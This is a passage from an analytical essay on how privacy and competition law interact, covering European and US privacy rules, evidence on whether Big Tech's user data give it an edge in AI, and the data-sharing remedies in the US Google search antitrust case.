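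Douglas takes a middle position. She accepts that competition and privacy often support each other, as when two browsers compete to be more private. Where they conflict, she wants courts to weigh both and presume that neither takes priority. Otherwise, she expects judges and agencies to lean toward competition, partly because the established theories barely address privacy as a separate body of law. Her approach might have served LinkedIn's users better. It would do less about toxic competition, where the problem is a lawful business model that large and small companies share.

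The choice of route matters most where the legislature has failed to act. In 2021 Accountable Tech, an advocacy group that Kak and Myers West cite, asked the FTC to prohibit behavioral advertising as an "unfair method of competition". The FTC would have been using a competition power to create the kind of direct rule that Bamberger and Corren want. It never adopted the ban, and a court might well have struck it down because Congress had not clearly given the agency that much authority.

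### The rules in Europe and the United States

The best counterexample to Bamberger and Corren's argument comes from Europe. In 2019, Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, ordered Facebook to stop combining its users' data with data from WhatsApp, Instagram and outside websites without their consent. Facebook argued that a competition authority had no power to apply privacy law. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (July 2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a competition authority may find a breach of the GDPR while investigating an abuse of dominance, as long as it consults the privacy regulators. The court also rejected Meta's main arguments for personalizing ads without consent. It held that people who refuse consent must still be able to use an equivalent version of the service, if necessary for an appropriate fee.

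The ruling covered first-party data and came through the joint enforcement that Kak and Myers West had called for three months earlier. But the process was slow. The German authority opened its investigation in 2016 and closed the case only in October 2024, after Meta gave users more control over how their accounts were combined.

The Digital Markets Act turns a similar idea into a general rule. Since March 2024, the largest platforms may not combine personal data from one of their main services with data from their other services, or from outside companies, unless the user consents. Users who refuse must get an equivalent service that uses less of their data. Meta had responded in November 2023 by offering Europeans a choice between personalized ads and a paid version without ads. In April 2025 the European Commission fined it €200 million because neither option was a free service that used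 less data. Meta later agreed to offer one from January 2026. The rule still depends on consent, which Kak and Myers West consider a failed way to protect privacy, and it doesn't limit what a platform collects within a single service, such as data on what people watch on YouTube.

About 20 US states had comprehensive privacy laws by the start of 2026. Most of these laws let people opt out of targeted advertising, but define it as advertising based on a person's activity on other companies' sites and apps. Stucke objects that the opt-out therefore doesn't cover first-party data. A Virginian who opts out everywhere will still see ads on Google based on earlier Google searches.

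Congress came closest to a national privacy law in 2022, when a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. Kak and Myers West praised its data minimization rules but listed it among the proposals that concentrate on third-party tracking. The bill never reached a vote in the full House, and neither did a successor, the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024.

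Maryland has gone further than most states. Its Online Data Privacy Act, which applies to the use of data starting in April 2026, lets a company collect only the personal data reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide a requested product or service. In most other states, a company can justify collecting data for any purpose it has disclosed. Maryland also forbids the sale of sensitive data, such as health information, even with consent. The limit on collection applies to first-party data, so it could stop a search engine from building advertising profiles of its users. But the law's definition of targeted advertising, like those in other states, excludes ads based on people's activity on a company's own sites, and a search engine could argue that it needs the profiles because ads pay for the free service. If Maryland's courts accept that argument, the state's standard will have the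 same weakness as the GDPR's.

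## Does Big Tech's data give it an advantage in AI? The evidence from 2023 to 2026

The AI Now Institute claims that behavioral data give a company an edge in consumer products such as assistants. This is narrower than the claim that companies with the most data will build the best general-purpose models. A company could have the best-informed assistant without having the best model, because a model learns language, facts and programming mostly from text. It gains little from a record of the shoes someone looked at last week, but an assistant that shops for that person could use the record.

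### Building the models

The broader claim relies on what economists call data network effects. A product with more users collects more data, the data improve the product, and the better product attracts more users, until newcomers can't catch up. In *From Data Myths to Data Reality*, Manne and Auer (2024) pointed out that generative AI had not developed this way. Google, Meta, Apple and Amazon had years of experience with AI and far more data than OpenAI, yet ChatGPT was by far the most successful chatbot.

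Manne and Auer also object to calling data a barrier to entry. They argue that companies use data to make products better or cheaper, so if data counts as a barrier, any improvement would too, and companies would have to compete less hard to let others in. This is a good reason not to punish a company just for having data, but it doesn't settle whether newcomers can catch up.

*Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, a 2025 Mercatus Center paper by Alden Abbott and Satya Marar, argues that developers without many users can get data elsewhere. They can collect text from the public web, license it from publishers, or use synthetic data generated by an AI model. Having the right data also matters more than having a lot. A facial recognition system for a large American city will do better with 100,000 varied faces than with a million faces of one sex or race. By November 2024, 16 labs had made models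 better than GPT-4, which had been well ahead of the field 14 months earlier.

Some of the paper's evidence is weaker than it looks. Abbott and Marar write that GPT-4 and Grok were trained entirely on public web data, but OpenAI said it also trained GPT-4 on licensed data. They also write that anyone can scrape the public posts that Meta trains its models on, but Meta's terms forbid this.

Still, their main point holds up. By their figures, ChatGPT had 59.5% of the chatbot market in January 2025, and Google's Gemini had 13.5%. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, started with a search engine or a social network. Apple has data from more than a billion devices, but it signed a multibillion-dollar deal to use Google's Gemini in Siri, as Sharma (2026) notes in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*.

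The startups succeeded without Big Tech's data on its users, but they relied on Big Tech for money and computing power. Microsoft financed OpenAI, Amazon and Google financed Anthropic, and all three investors let the startups they backed use their data centers.

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief, gives a mixed assessment. From January 2024 to April 2026, the number of developers of language models rose from 9 to 47, and quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80%. Eight developers, a mix of Big Tech companies and AI specialists, now offer the best performance available at some price, compared with two developers three years earlier, and few hold such a position for more than a few months. Yet the OECD expects the risks to competition to grow, including those from exclusive data deals and user feedback. It bases this forecast partly on what happened in search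 and social media.

The case for a data advantage is stronger in video. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit AI training data, examined nearly 4,000 public datasets in 2024 and found that over 70% of the video data came from YouTube. Google owns YouTube, trains its own models on the videos and tells other companies that doing so breaks its terms. But people outside Google compiled many of these datasets despite the terms. The audit also did not cover the private datasets that large developers use.

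Myers West said the concentration raises the question of how Google will make the data available to competitors, according to the AI Now Institute. This sounds different from "Toxic Competition", which opposed data sharing, though a published video is less private than a record of what someone watches.

*Layered Data, Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of data: a company's own data, licensed data, material from the public web, and synthetic data. Radsch, who works at the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, thinks it is a mistake to assess them separately because each makes the others more valuable. For example, synthetic data are only as good as the model that generates them, and that model needed real data first.

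Large companies can also control access to data that they don't own. Publishers have found that they can't keep their articles out of Google's AI summaries without risking their place in its search results. A small developer can't put that pressure on publishers. After Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit, Google was the only search engine that could show new Reddit discussions, because Reddit blocked the others.

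But Radsch also found that exclusive licenses are extremely rare, and concluded that licensed data are unlikely to be decisive while that remains true. The paper doesn't measure how much any kind of data improves a model. It counts OpenAI among the dominant companies, though OpenAI had almost no consumer users before ChatGPT. If OpenAI could become dominant from that position, old stores of user data were not essential.

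### What an assistant knows about its user

Behavioral data become more useful once a company has a good model and wants to adapt it to one person. In January 2026, Google introduced Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini draw on a user's Gmail, photos, and search and YouTube history if the user agrees. If someone planning a weekend away asked for a restaurant, Gemini could find the hotel booking in their email and suggest a restaurant near the hotel. A new company would have to ask the user for this information.

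ChatGPT and Claude can also read a person's Gmail if the person connects the account. This reduces Google's advantage but doesn't remove it, because Google sets the terms of the connection and has its own assistant built into its products.

Since December 2025, Meta has also used people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the ads and posts they see, except in the EU, Britain and South Korea. A user who asks about hiking trails may see ads for boots. Meta excludes some sensitive subjects, such as religion and health, but people who use the assistant can't opt out of the rest.

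The chatbot makers are building up their own first-party data. ChatGPT was receiving about 2.5 billion prompts a day in 2025, and since that April it has been able to draw on a user's past conversations. In early 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on its free and cheapest paid versions. It said that it would not sell conversations to advertisers and that users could turn personalization off. Matching an ad to the current conversation is close to contextual advertising, but using remembered conversations makes it behavioral.

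This evidence supports the idea of toxic competition better than that of a lasting data advantage. OpenAI overcame a huge disadvantage in data, and then had the same incentive as Google and Meta to make money from what its users told it. Competition has not pushed every company the same way, though. Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads, which is easier for a company paid mostly by businesses and subscribers. But since 2025 it has trained its models on consumers' conversations unless they opt out.

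There is little public evidence on how much personal data improve an assistant. Google and Meta clearly think the data are worth having, but Meta's change could pay for itself through better-targeted ads even if its assistant's answers did not improve.

### The Google search case

The best evidence on how data affects a product comes from web search. Search also matters directly to AI, because chatbots look up recent facts in a search index, a database of web pages. Kak and Myers West noted that Microsoft had threatened in March 2023 to restrict customers' access to Bing's search data if they used it to build competing chatbots.

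In 2020, the U.S. Justice Department and a group of states sued Google over its payments to be the default search engine in browsers such as Apple's Safari and on Android phones. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads that appear with the results. The Justice Department's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) describes the cycle Mehta found. The defaults brought Google more queries, which helped it improve its results. Better results brought more users and advertising revenue, and Google spent some of that revenue, $26 billion a year, on more defaults.

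This is a data network effect, but Manne and Auer's objection doesn't apply to it. Mehta held Google liable for the exclusive contracts that kept the data from its competitors, not for using data to improve its search engine.

Google receives about 90% of search queries and Bing about 6%, according to *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect*, a 2025 commentary in Tech Policy Press from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy center. Google collects as much data on queries and clicks in 13 months as Bing does in 17 years. An expert for the government examined a sample of queries and found that 93% of them had appeared only on Google. More queries seem to improve a search engine, because Bing is almost as good as Google on Windows desktops, where it gets more queries as the default in Microsoft's browser.

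In September 2025, Mehta granted only part of what the government wanted.

| | The government's request | Mehta's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Search index | regular copies of a list of pages, with signs of their popularity and quality | one copy without those signs |
| Queries and clicks | regular copies | at least two copies |
| User data for training AI search features | regular copies | no sharing |
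| Payments for defaults | a ban | allowed, but not for exclusivity |
| Chrome browser | a sale | no sale |

Google must also supply competitors with search results and text ads for five years. In the first year, a competitor may use Google's results for up to 40% of its queries. The limit then falls to encourage competitors to build their own indexes.

To qualify, a company must have a plan to compete in search or against it, and meet privacy and security standards. AI companies can qualify because a chatbot that consults a search index does some of the same work as a search engine. The Washington Legal Foundation's *United States v. Google LLC* (2026) objects that this extends the order to AI markets that the trial never examined. The government answers that chatbots were barely a factor during the 2023 trial, and that Mehta had to deal with the market as it was in 2025. The rise of chatbots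 also helped Google, because Mehta thought AI companies could afford to compete for defaults, which made him more willing to let Google keep paying for them.

### Sharing search data without exposing users

The order is a useful test of Kak and Myers West's objection that data sharing puts the same personal records in more hands. The objection hardly applies to the index, because a list of web pages doesn't reveal anyone's searches. But queries can identify people even without their names. In 2006, AOL published the searches of about 650,000 users with numbers in place of names, and reporters soon identified one of them, a woman in Georgia, from her searches.

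Removing rare queries would protect people like her, but Google's competitors need those queries most because they already see plenty of the common ones. The EU's Digital Markets Act also requires Google to share search data, and the search company DuckDuckGo complained that Google's privacy filter would remove about 99% of distinct queries. Few companies are known to buy the data. So a regulator will find it hard to protect users and also make the data useful. A committee of technical experts will advise on how to balance the two in the American case.

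The risk also depends on what the recipients do with the data. A search engine can use clicks to rank its results without building profiles of anyone. An AI company that sells ads might want to build them, and if the safeguards allowed it, Kak and Myers West's objection would apply in full.

The Knight-Georgetown commentary instead objects that the data will be too sparse and too old. Two copies of the data will leave competitors far behind because, according to Google, 15% of each day's queries are new. A single copy of the index shows when Google last visited a page, but not how often it returns. Sharma, an economist whose research on the order received funding from one of Google's competitors, is more hopeful. The order supplies only some of what a search engine needs, but Sharma thinks fresh data at a price based on cost could support smaller competitors, such as search engines that sell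 privacy or subscriptions.

### How much the data would help

Google appealed in January 2026. It argues that it won "fair and square" because Apple and Mozilla chose the best search engine, as MediaPost reported in *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. It also argues that Mehta should have worked out how much ground competitors would have gained without the contracts and restored only that much. The government replies that no one can reconstruct such a market after more than a decade, and that the appeals court didn't require this in the 2001 Microsoft case. The government is probably right about the law, but without some estimate it is hard to know whether the order gives competitors too much or too little.

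For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and three other economists recruited Americans who search on desktop computers and asked some of the Google users to choose a search engine. This raised Bing's share by only 1.1 percentage points. They paid others to use Bing for two weeks, and a third of those who accepted preferred to keep it afterwards. When they changed people's default to Bing, many never switched back.

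The economists then used Bing's records to estimate how its results improve as it collects more data on queries and clicks. They predicted that Google's data would make Bing somewhat better but have only a small effect on its market share. Many people use Google out of habit or because they have never tried anything else, and they would not notice that Bing had improved.

This estimate is a problem for both the order and the broader theory of data advantage, but it has limits. The experiment left out phones, where Bing receives only about 1% of queries. Bing also has years of data, and each additional query usually improves a search engine less than the one before. An AI company with almost no click data might gain much more.

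The results suggest that defaults matter more than data, which supports the government's own appeal for the court to reconsider a ban on the payments. Mehta had declined to ban them because Apple, Mozilla and others might lose revenue, although he admitted that they would probably stay with Google, which can pay more. Alissa Cooper, Amelia Fletcher, Martin Gaynor and colleagues (2026), in *Brief of Economists and Legal & Technology Scholars as Amici Curiae*, argue that a competitor can't make much use of the shared data if it can't reach users. As a compromise, they propose letting Google pay for the default on only a fraction of devices. Apple and the others would keep some of the money, and AI companies could bid for the remaining devices without having to outbid Google.

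The court refused in May 2026 to suspend the data-sharing requirement during the appeals, so the parties are now arguing about how to carry it out. Google says the government's demands exceed Mehta's order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Both sides asked the appeals court to hear the appeals as soon as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The appeals were still pending at the start of December. Mehta has said he will reconsider a payment ban if the order doesn't restore competition.

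### AI Now's turn to computing power

The AI Now Institute soon emphasized computing power more. *Computational Power and AI* (September 2023), by Jai Vipra and Myers West, traces the supply chain from chip factories to the data centers of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and the three cloud companies rent them to startups whose products compete with their own. Vipra and Myers West consider separating the cloud business from the development of AI models, so that startups would not depend on a competitor. *Artificial Power*, the institute's 2025 Landscape report, still lists data as one of several Big Tech advantages, along with data centers and control of the products through which people use AI.

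Events since 2023 support this emphasis. The OECD puts the capital spending of the five largest American technology companies at $400 billion in 2025 and cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. Few startups could raise that much, but several have found enough text to train a leading model. Limits on data collection would do little to reduce the large companies' spending advantage. But Kak and Myers West's objection to sharing data doesn't apply to computing power, because a cloud company can rent its chips to a competitor without handing over anyone's personal records.
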